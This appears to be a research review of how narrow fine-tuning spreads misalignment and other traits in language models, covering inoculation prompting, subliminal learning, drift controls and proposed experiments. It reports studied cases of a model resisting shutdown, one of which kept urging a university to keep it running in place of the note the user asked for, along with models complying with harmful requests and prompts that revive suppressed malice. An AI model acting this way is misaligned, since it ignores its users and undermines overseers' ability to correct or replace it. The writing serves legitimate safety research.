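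Any large change to a model may also weaken its safety training. Developers teach a model to be safe late in its training, and later fine-tuning might damage what it learned, whatever the fine-tuning data contains. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. This is compatible with weakened safety training, but under any explanation we would expect a model that learns more from harmful data to become more harmful.

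In a more informative experiment, they trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on a Stack Exchange site. Both datasets caused some misalignment, which suggests that a change of source can do some damage even when the content is good. The downvoted answers caused more, which suggests that quality matters too. But even upvoted forum answers can be brusque, so this isn't a pure test of erosion.

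In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample to the simplest version of the erosion theory. They trained four models on acceptable advice about choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, then asked about fairness between men and women at work. On those questions, the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%, but on the eight usual questions it stayed at 2% or below. If every change to a model wore away its safety training, the misalignment should have been broader. But advice about cattle is unremarkable for a chatbot, so these models may have changed less than those trained on excrement, and the experiment doesn't rule out erosion after a larger change.

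The last explanation is that models represent taste and morality together. A model might have one general notion of "good" that covers music, manners and conduct, so training it to prefer bad music would also push it towards bad deeds. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested a similar idea with 68 sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar. People and models rated each sentence on both. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while those of the model Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

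The confusion remained when the researchers matched the sentences for how predictable the model found them, so it isn't simply a reaction to unusual sentences. Immoral content lowered the ratings for grammar, but bad grammar hardly affected the ratings for morality. Training on bad taste would have to act in the opposite direction, from taste to morals. This could still happen if a model uses its sense of morality when it judges grammar or taste, because teaching it to prefer the worse option could disturb that sense.

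Cho and colleagues did not test aesthetic value, which is the larger gap. They also found the confusion between grammar and morality mainly in open models, whereas Woodruff's main result comes from the closed GPT-4.1. Li, Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Qwen. The internal change that accompanies misalignment from unpopular tastes points in nearly the same direction as the one from bad medical advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). When the same tastes appear as code, the similarity is −0.12. So taste and harm can share a direction, but whether they do depends on more than the norms the tastes violate, because the tastes are equally bad in both formats. In a brief follow-up, megasilverfist reports at least two distinct directions of misalignment when models trained on profanity are included.

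### Experiments that would tell them apart

The existing controls vary several things at once. Popular tastes are more conventional than unpopular ones, easier for the model to predict, and less likely to come from someone who wants to provoke. Readers of Woodruff's post suggested ways to separate these features. One was to have the model express its unpopular tastes with embarrassment, which keeps the unpopular tastes but removes the provocation. Another was to reverse what counts as popular, for example by setting the conversation among doom metal fans, where praising Taylor Swift would be the odd choice.

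Unpopular opinions that are kind or sensible would also help show what a model trained on unpopular tastes has learned. When one reader asked Claude for some, it argued against the popular career advice to follow your passion, saying this often leads to disappointment. If the trained model keeps giving sound but unpopular advice like this, it has probably learned to be contrary, but if it starts recommending whatever does the most harm, it has learned something worse than contrariness.

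The table gives the level of misalignment that each explanation would lead us to expect in four possible experiments. It assumes that the first three change the model about as much as the original unpopular tastes did:

| Training answers | Hostile speaker | Strange means unaligned | Eroded safety training | Shared norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, confessed with embarrassment | Low | High | High | High |
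| Kind but unpopular advice, matched for starting loss | Low | High | High | Low |
| Ordinary answers, with training continued until the model has changed as much | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Popular but harmful advice from someone who means well | Low | Low | Low | High |

Each explanation predicts a different column of results, so the four experiments together could distinguish them. A mixed result is quite likely, because several causes may operate at once. The predictions are also less exact than they look in the table. For example, a model might treat someone who gives harmful but popular advice as careless, which would raise misalignment a little even if the first explanation is correct.

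The second and third experiments need the most care. Matching the starting loss makes two sets of answers equally hard for the model to predict, but training on them could still change its parameters by different amounts, so it would be safer to measure both the loss and the parameter change. On present evidence, the inferred speaker probably explains the most, because it also accounts for the Victorian birds and the foul-mouthed radical, but the upvoted chemistry answers make it hard to rule out erosion.

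### What this means for haiku and colours

Nobody appears to have measured which character traits a model associates with an arbitrary habit of answering in haiku, so this paragraph extrapolates from the experiments above. Someone who answers a tax question in haiku is probably playing a game or a part. That reflects far less badly on the speaker than a taste for fake half-timbered shopping centres, but it could still affect answers to the usual test questions. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a model that has taken on a playful character might well write three lines of mock tyranny, and a judge would count them as misaligned.

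The swearing experiment suggests having another model rewrite each haiku as plain prose before scoring, then comparing the scores of the two versions. If the prose scores much better, the judge was reacting to the verse, but if both versions propose to enslave humanity, the problem is in the answer itself. The prose version will still lack any warning that the haiku left out, so the researcher also needs the short-prose control described earlier.

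Haiku are also associated with Japan. If training a model to name Israeli dishes can make it more partisan about Israel, training it on a thousand haiku about cherry blossom and temple bells might change its answers about Japan. An experimenter could avoid the traditional imagery and add a few political questions to the test to see whether the form alone has this effect. It would also be wise not to combine several related habits. Answering in haiku, preferring green tea and liking old swords are each harmless, but together they suggest a stereotype, much as the 90 biographical facts did.

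Colours seem safer, but their associations differ. Red is associated with blood, alarms and revolution, with the Republican Party in the United States, and with luck in China, so a model might treat a habit of mentioning red differently depending on the language of the conversation. The closest thing to a measurement is a single response from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave blue 0.6 and tile 0.5 when a forum reader asked it to place words on a moral scale from 0 to 1. This proves little, but researchers could easily ask several models to rate a dozen colours many times for morality, popularity and hostility, and choose two or three with similar ratings.

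Researchers should also compare the starting losses. Answers that differ only in whether they mention blue or green should have similar starting losses, so a later difference between the two copies would be hard to attribute to the size of the change. Haiku and plain prose will almost certainly have very different starting losses, as the crude and ordinary answers did. The seven-five-seven poem suggested earlier should be closer to haiku, and researchers can check this on the original model before training.

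## Changes caused by fine-tuning whatever the trait

Suppose a model trained to mention blue becomes slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Blue may carry a hidden meaning for the model, as the old bird names did. It's also possible that training on green, or on ordinary answers that mention no colour, would have caused the same change. Choosing a harmless habit doesn't rule out this second explanation, so the probe still needs controls.

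### Side effects of 24 traits

The broadest measurements of such side effects come from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, published in October 2026. The researchers chose 24 traits, including narcissism, sycophancy, cooperation and concern for animals, and brought out each one in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight sample answers placed before the question
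- supervised fine-tuning on 50 answers that show the trait
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method with every model. After each run they scored the model on all 24 traits. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z(B after eliciting A) − z(B before).

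To calculate z, they convert the judge's score s for each answer, from 0 to 100, to log-odds, ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]. They average these over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation, which puts all the traits on a common scale. Log-odds give more weight to changes near either end of the judge's scale. A rise from 90 to 97 adds 1.17 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50 to 65 adds 0.61.

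In the median run, the other traits changed on average 0.27 times as much as the intended one. This ratio was similar for all four methods. It ignores the direction of each change, so random noise makes it somewhat larger.

Some of this spillover is drift. The researchers estimated it by averaging the changes in each trait over all the runs aimed at other traits. They also fine-tuned three copies of each model on datasets built in the same way but designed to bring out nothing in particular. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two estimates agree on the direction of these changes but not on their size:

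| Trait | Drift | Change after "nothing in particular" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Drift is roughly three to five times as large with the trait datasets as with the neutral ones, so the trait datasets probably share something that the neutral ones lack. For example, answers written to display any trait may be more opinionated. An average over many traits is therefore a poor substitute for a neutral dataset.

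Qwen3.5-9B's drift also resembles a return to its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two models, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. This suggests that fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

Several traits that sound harmless raised worrying ones in all three models. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. But drift alone raised harmful compliance by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, so much of the 0.84 may have little to do with cooperation. (The larger figure is an average over three models, so the two can't simply be subtracted.)

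Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor the models themselves predicted these side effects well. Claude could read the test questions and the judge's instructions but not the results, and its forecasts had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the fine-tuning spillover. The models' forecasts about themselves reached 0.24. Assuming that every trait has the same side effects worked better, with a correlation of 0.58. The best forecast came from running the same fine-tuning on the other two models (0.71), though this saves little work.

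The study used one training run per combination, and its training answers never showed one trait entirely on its own. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the spillover comes from the training process and how much from hints in the data.

### Many datasets, one direction

Drift also appears in models' internal activity. In an earlier version of the same study, the researchers measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits changed a small Qwen model's average activity on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, even when the two traits were opposites. About half the length of each change lay along a single shared direction.

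*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which tracks seven traits during training, reports a similar pattern. In Llama and Gemma, almost every dataset moved the model in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.98), whether or not it caused emergent misalignment. The dangerous datasets tended to move the models further, and in Mistral and Qwen the direction also differed somewhat from that of the other datasets.

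A researcher who looks only at the dataset of interest can mistake a change that other datasets also cause for one specific to that dataset. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how the first step of training would change Qwen2.5-14B's answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code made misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones, but ordinary chat data had a slightly larger effect, even though chat is clearly not more corrupting than insecure code.

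The educational control was more informative because it used identical code. The insecure version pushed harder than the educational one for 69% of the groups of test questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. The coder's apparent intent therefore had a small effect, which only a closely matched pair could reveal. After 375 steps of training, Nadaf no longer found this effect in the model's answers. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational copies.

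The amount of training data also matters. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems and measured its "Dark Triad" traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. These changed clearly only when the training data reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With an added penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, they barely changed at any data size.

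Using such a penalty to remove drift from a toy experiment may also remove the effect under study. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a similar penalty, strongest at the start of training, to student models learning from the maths solutions of teacher models that favoured a particular animal. It cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the students' maths improved almost as much as without it. This is useful for a developer who wants only the maths improvement, but it would suppress the effect that a researcher studying how far a preference spreads is trying to measure.

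### What matched controls reveal

A matched control measures the drift without removing it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) accounts for the erosion of safety training by comparing all its models with a common fine-tuned baseline instead of with the original model. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* goes further and uses a control for each of its 13 datasets on each of 8 models, for a total of 104 control adapters.

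The benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each, it expresses the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20% to 40% therefore counts as 0.25. The controls changed by an average of −0.023 (standard deviation 0.063), while their harmful counterparts changed by an average of 0.233. So training on well-behaved answers to the same questions caused almost no misalignment overall.

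This is much less change than the 24-trait study found, but the two results are compatible. The benchmark measures misconduct rather than personality, most of its controls contain ordinary good answers, and its learning rate was a twentieth of the other study's (though learning rates are only roughly comparable between setups). There is no standard amount of drift that researchers can subtract.

The near-zero average also hides a change in deception. The controls scored 0.114 lower on deception than the original models, while the models trained on harmful datasets scored 0.429 higher, a gap of 0.543. Comparing the harmful models only with the originals would therefore underestimate the effect of the bad answers.

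Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code control is the only one without matching prompts, so the researchers suspect that training on code in general caused part of the shift. Yet the other seven models trained on the same secure code without a comparable rise. Ministral also changed more than any other model across the benchmark's harmful datasets. Each combination was run only once, so the result could be partly due to chance.

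Controls can be just as informative when the trait is trivial. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. This seems to show that a model generalises a habit better when it learns the rule behind it.

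But the rate still reached 62.5% when the researchers instead used a sentence stating only that the question was one of a larger set of problems. About three-fifths of the improvement required no mention of boxes. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for the effect. Stating the rule does seem to help, but without the filler comparison, the whole improvement would have been attributed to it.

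### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training can change a model's internal activity even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, recorded both models' internal activity at the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference.

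One of the models was a Qwen student that had learned a preference for cats from a teacher's number lists. When the researchers translated the average difference into words, the most probable ones included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the web texts nor the number lists had mentioned cats. They also magnified the difference, used it as a steering vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The reply began with a cosy cat coffee.

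To check that they weren't just seeing what they expected, the researchers gave the traces to a GPT-5 agent that had not been told how each model was trained. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases when it had the traces and could ask the model five questions, compared with 39% when it had no traces but could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the marks are a form of overfitting. If every training example involves the same concept, a model can predict better by keeping that concept active all the time. They tested this on models trained on documents about false facts, such as bad advice for baking cakes. When they replaced a model's activity along the traced direction with the original model's activity, it predicted the training documents less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted ordinary web text better, as we would expect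 if the mark were a bias that helps only on the training data.

To reduce these traces, they mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, with a larger effect on one small Llama model than on the other two.

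This makes the result of a colour experiment ambiguous when blue turns up somewhere new. If all the training answers mention blue, the model may keep the idea of blue active whatever it is reading. It would then mention blue in tax advice without having learned any general rule about how to answer. Mixing in unrelated text should weaken this bias, but ordinary chat replies without blue would also teach the model that some replies don't need it, much as the clean French answers taught a model to drop its capitals. Plain web text is less likely to do this because it doesn't show the Assistant answering anyone.

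### Damage to models with artificial quirks

Models trained to have a peculiar habit or secret can get worse at unrelated things. Researchers tested a range of such models and found that most had less consistent preferences than their originals and followed instructions less well, even when they still did well on a standard knowledge test. Several Qwen models trained on documents about a fictional AI mentioned names from those documents in 15.2% of 18,584 replies. In a sample of 300 of these replies, the models had brought up the names for no apparent reason 41% of the time.

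These models had undergone much heavier training than a model would need to learn to mention a colour, and some of the damage was avoidable. One model used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model, because its developers had trained it in a format with no reasoning.

The influence of whoever wrote the training answers is harder to avoid. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* trained a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, to care about animal welfare, using answers rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or the student itself. The student kept more of its ability on a test of difficult science questions when trained on its own rewrites, but GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the trait more strongly. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites also lowered the student's science scores, while a larger Qwen model's did hardly more harm than the student's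 own. The damage seems to depend on how closely the text resembles the student's normal writing, not on how capable the writer is.

Mixing a model's own answers to ordinary requests into the training data can prevent most of this damage. A larger Qwen model trained on Claude's answers kept most of the ability it otherwise lost, along with the trained behaviour, when its own answers were mixed in from the start. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not help. When the model's own answers were added only after the main training, its ability recovered but the trained behaviour weakened.

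The writer can also influence the student's personality. In an appendix to the 24-trait study, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on other models' answers, with no instruction to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the writer, with a correlation of 0.90 when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 0.71 when it was GPT-4.1 mini. When the writer was a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. So if GPT-4.1 mini writes the blue answers and Llama becomes more cautious, the caution may come from GPT-4.1 mini.

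### Accidental links between format and behaviour

The original model is not a blank slate either, because its developers' training has already linked some behaviours to superficial features of a prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several of these links in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data:

| Feature of the prompt | Unwanted behaviour | Likely source in the training data |
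|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code nobody asked for | About 85% of the uses of "elucidate" come from one coding dataset |
| Mathematical typesetting commands | Invents the output of a software tool it can't use | One maths dataset combines such commands with answers that use the tool |
| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true facts | About 250 examples correct false claims worded this way |

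The last link made Tülu 3 deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, the researchers trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models were less likely to deny true claims when the researchers removed the corrections of false claims or added examples that confirm true ones.

Such links can also lower a model's test scores. Murray and colleagues reworded logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The questions required the same reasoning, but the new style made Tülu 3 give one-word answers. Its answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

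A toy dataset can create similar links. If the blue answers all follow short, casual questions, the model may learn to mention blue only after such questions. A test on formal tax queries would then seem to show that the habit doesn't spread between subjects. The haiku has a further problem, because a model may already associate short lines with particular kinds of task. Researchers can reduce both risks by varying the length, tone and layout of the questions within each subject, in training and testing.

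### Comparison models for a colour experiment

A colour experiment could start with 2,000 varied everyday questions. The original model answers each one, then rewrites its answer several times. The rewriting instructions are the same except for the detail they ask it to add. Each set of rewrites trains a separate copy, with the same settings and order of questions:

| Copy | Training answers | What it helps to measure |
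|---|---|---|
| Blue | A passing mention of blue | The habit under study |
| Green and orange (two copies) | The same, with another colour | Associations particular to blue |
| Plain detail | A harmless detail with no colour | Drift |
| Blue, other writer | Blue mentions added by another developer's model | The influence of the writer |
| Blue with web text | The blue answers plus ordinary web text | Bias from narrow training |
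| Plain detail with web text | The plain answers plus the same web text | Drift in the mixed training |

The original model, before fine-tuning, is the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that it complies with 4% of harmful requests, the plain-detail copy with 7%, and the blue, green and orange copies with 9% each. Of the blue copy's 5-point rise, 3 points are drift and 2 come from mentioning colours, so none is specific to blue. If the green and orange copies had stayed at 7%, the 2 points would be due to blue. The third colour is needed because a difference between blue and green alone could mean either that blue raised the rate or that green lowered it.

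The model should name the colours at similar rates before fine-tuning. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that training a model on the answers of a teacher with no favourite animal could still change how likely the model was to name a given animal, and that the changes were larger for animals it already named often. The copies should also learn their colours about equally well, since the 24-trait study found that spillover tends to grow with the strength of the trained trait. If the blue copy names blue in 95% of its answers and the green copy names green in 60%, an earlier checkpoint of the blue copy may make a fairer comparison.

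Each copy needs several training runs with different random seeds and more test answers than most studies collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 9% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 2,900 independent answers from each copy. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so most of the 2,900 should come from different questions.

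## Whether results from neutral behaviours hold for harmful ones

Researchers study neutral traits involving colours, capitals and bees mainly in the hope that what they learn also applies to deceit or malice. The experiments described earlier give some signs that it does. Sabotage passed from story characters to the Assistant much as the bee trait had, and judges transmitted rudeness as well as a liking for particular animals. The best check is to test a neutral trait and a harmful one in the same experiment, but only a few studies have done this.

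### Prompts that bring back a suppressed trait

Inoculation prompting means instructing a model to show the unwanted trait during training. It often hides the trait without removing it, and harmless-sounding prompts can bring it back. For example, "You write secure code" can revive misalignment in a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models trained on biographical facts about Hitler, and found that telling them to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character made them more misaligned.

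*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests whether prompts bring back a suppressed trait by putting the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. For the harmful trait, the researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice, always with the evil-assistant prompt. For the neutral trait, they used maths solutions in capitalised French and other languages, with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." They tried 18 prompts on the models trained on bad advice and 20 on those trained on capitalised text, and measured how often each prompt brought the trait back. The prompts for capitals ranged from "Write like a royal herald" to "Use lowercase only."

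They recorded the model's internal activity h at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The similarity score for a test prompt t is

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where μ is the average activity at the same point across the training examples. They used different questions to measure similarity and behaviour, so shared questions can't explain the correlations:

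| Suppressed trait | Model size | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with text similarity | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 | 27 |
| Capitals | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 | 47 |
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 32 |

Internal similarity predicted both traits well, and better than text similarity between the prompts did. Text similarity probably failed for capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training prompt but means the opposite, while a prompt about a town crier shares almost no words with it.

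Capitals were easiest to predict from a layer almost at the output, and misalignment from one somewhat past the middle (the smaller model has 28 layers and the larger one 48). The researchers suggest that capitals are a surface feature and misalignment a more abstract one, closer to a persona. This is plausible, but the result with capitals may have a more mundane explanation. Near the output, the activity at the last prompt token is almost the model's prediction of its first word, so two prompts may look similar there because the model is about to start both answers with a capitalised word. This explanation doesn't fit misalignment, since no single first word marks an answer as misaligned.

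The evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. To test for causation, they could push the model's activity towards the training state under an ordinary prompt and check whether the trait came back. With only two traits, we can't tell whether the layers differ because one trait is harmful or because the other is a format. A harmless habit that affects the whole character, such as talking like a pirate, might also be easiest to predict from the middle layers.

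### Capitals mixed with evil, invention and flattery

Another group of researchers built six datasets, each combining a trait worth keeping with a harmful one. The trait worth keeping was either writing in capitals or citing sources, and the harmful trait was evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Every answer showed the trait worth keeping, and half also showed the harmful one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset in three ways: with its ordinary prompt throughout, with an inoculation prompt on every example, and with the inoculation prompt only on the harmful examples.

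Inoculating only the harmful half of the data suppressed the harmful trait and kept more of the capitals than inoculating everything did. With cited sources, the two methods gave almost the same results, so a developer who had tested only capitals would have overestimated how much the selective method helps. Citing sources was also less harmless than it seems. Hallucination stayed common in all three datasets with cited sources, perhaps because the model that added the citations had invented some of them.

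The harmful traits also spread to one another. For example, training on evil answers made the model hallucinate and flatter more. Some of this could be drift from the clean capitalised answers, since the researchers did not train a copy on those alone. But inoculating only the evil half suppressed the spread about as well as inoculating everything, even though the model still trained on the clean half under its ordinary prompt. Any drift from the clean half should have remained, so the evil answers probably caused most of the spread.

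The researchers also tried writing the inoculation prompt automatically, which would help anyone who doesn't know in advance which trait to suppress. They based the prompts on the internal features that best distinguished the training answers from the model's own. These prompts suppressed the harmful trait in the data, but in some cases they did not suppress the other harmful traits that came with it. A test on capitalised Spanish would not have exposed this weakness, because neither writing in capitals nor writing in Spanish is known to produce other traits.

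They also checked for conditionalization with the dataset that combined evil with capitals. An irrelevant sentence about bananas seemed to inoculate the model too, but its effect weakened when they changed the test prompt slightly. The real inoculation prompt kept working, though the capitals became less common. These results all come from single training runs and 20 test questions per trait, so small differences may be due to chance.

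### Owls and malice in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning allows a closer comparison, because the training text is a list of numbers whichever trait the teacher has. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, compared a preference for owls with malicious answers. They gave each list r a score,

G = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt),

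which is positive if the trait prompt makes the list more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list has a probability of 0.012 under the owl prompt and 0.010 under each neutral one. Its score is then ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Individual lists can score below zero, but the expected score of lists written under the trait prompt can't be negative. It equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That is true of any trait, good or bad.

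The researchers sorted the lists into ten groups by length-adjusted score and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. They measured how far each student had moved towards the trait using the probabilities it assigned to a fixed set of answers. In Qwen, a group's average score correlated with this movement at 0.835 for owls and 0.845 for malice. In Llama, the correlations were 0.805 and 0.769. For single examples and single training steps, the correlations were below 0.3 for both traits, so the movement towards the trait seems to build up from many small, unreliable effects.

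A penalty on movement towards the trait also reduced both behaviours in Qwen. It cut the owl rate from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. It cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, but the original model gave none. A developer who tested this defence only on owls would have overestimated how well it prevents malicious answers.

The amount of transfer was much less consistent than the mechanism. In another experiment, students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring lists from a teacher of the same model:

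| Model | Names the owl | Gives malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | 29.3% | 8.2% |

Gemma is the most susceptible of the three models to picking up a preference for owls, but Qwen is the most susceptible to malice, so a developer can't use an owl experiment to decide which model to worry about. However, owl results don't reliably predict results for other animals either. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, Llama students named the owl in 17.8% of answers on average, but named none of the other four animals in more than 1%. The mismatch between owls and malice may therefore be due mostly to variation between traits in general, rather than to malice being harmful.

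For both traits, however, transfer was weaker when the teacher and student were different models than when they were the same model. This held for all six pairs of models.

### Why a narrow lesson in harm is hard to keep narrow

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by becoming reckless only about medicine or about everything. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* concludes that the second, general solution is more efficient and more stable, which roughly means that it achieves more with a small change to the model and is harder to undo. According to the summary in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, this is why fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution.

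Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule of a single fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned on other subjects. This is consistent with narrow solutions being hard to reach, but failing to find one is weak evidence, especially since they varied only the schedule.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved their state every few steps. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly learned to write the code. If the general solution were simply easier to find, it should have appeared early. The two findings are still compatible if a model first learns the code and then moves towards the general solution as training reduces the remaining errors.

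If fine-tuning favours the general version of any habit, misalignment spreads for the same reason a harmless habit such as writing haiku would, so haiku are a good way to study it. That would not hold if fine-tuning favours the general version only for harmful habits. The evidence from neutral traits is mixed. The model trained to box its maths answers seldom boxed its answers on other subjects, so the narrow habit was evidently easy to learn, but capitalised Spanish spread readily from maths to everyday requests. This difference may be entirely because boxes go with maths in ordinary text and capitals don't.

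### The case for generalising

The training algorithm applies the same procedure to harmful and neutral data, such as an answer that recommends an overdose and one that recommends a blue folder. Results that follow from the algorithm alone, such as the sign of the average score in Liu and colleagues' study, must therefore hold for both.

Neutral traits are also easier to measure, because many don't need a judge model. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their judge's harmfulness scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. An experiment with such a noisy measure needs many more answers to detect the same effect, and a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

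Some lessons have also carried over in practice. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* found that stating the rule made boxed answers spread, then tried a similar approach on self-preservation. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to argue against being shut down or replaced, and tested it in 36 simulated conversations. The trait was strongest when the training answers spelled out why it mattered that the model keep running. In one conversation, the model was working on a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it available. However, the comparison answers also contained practical arguments for keeping the model running, so the experiment shows that a more explicit reason strengthens the trait, but not what happens when no reason is given.

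Li, Dai and colleagues provide a different kind of support, having found that their fine-tuned models gave the most harmful answers to questions that resembled the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from that data, as measured in the original model's internal activity (average correlation −0.73). They conclude that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of a model generalising from its data. If they are right, a habit of mentioning blue should fade with distance in the same way. All 12 combinations used harmful data, so this prediction still needs testing.

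### The case against

The main objection is that harmful data activates something neutral data does not. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace of four directions for each of four subject areas. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, those from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 by chance.

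Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. Adding the persona subspace to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If misalignment depends on a representation of reckless speakers that the model already has before fine-tuning, an experiment with bees may miss the most important part of the process.

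There are two good replies. First, the removal also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself, so we can't tell whether it prevented the spread or just the learning. Second, the model seems to have an existing representation of style too. When Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts in writing style, the subspaces from different subjects overlapped even more (0.801). Nadaf notes that part of the reason may be that formal writing looks much the same in medicine as in programming. Still, the result suggests that capitals might also spread through an existing representation. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so harmful and stylistic traits could spread in similar ways through mostly separate subspaces.

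Li, Dai and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that harmful traits share a single route. They extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The copy's misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the direction extracted from the copy itself lowered the rate to 1.30%. This suggests that results may fail to carry over between harmful datasets, as well as from neutral traits to harmful ones.

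Results for one neutral trait can also be a poor guide to results for another. One group of researchers used seven training methods to give 54 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, then tried to detect it from the models' internal activity. The training methods that made detection easiest differed between quirks. This is a strong argument against relying on a single quirk as a probe, but using several could show which results depend on the choice of quirk.

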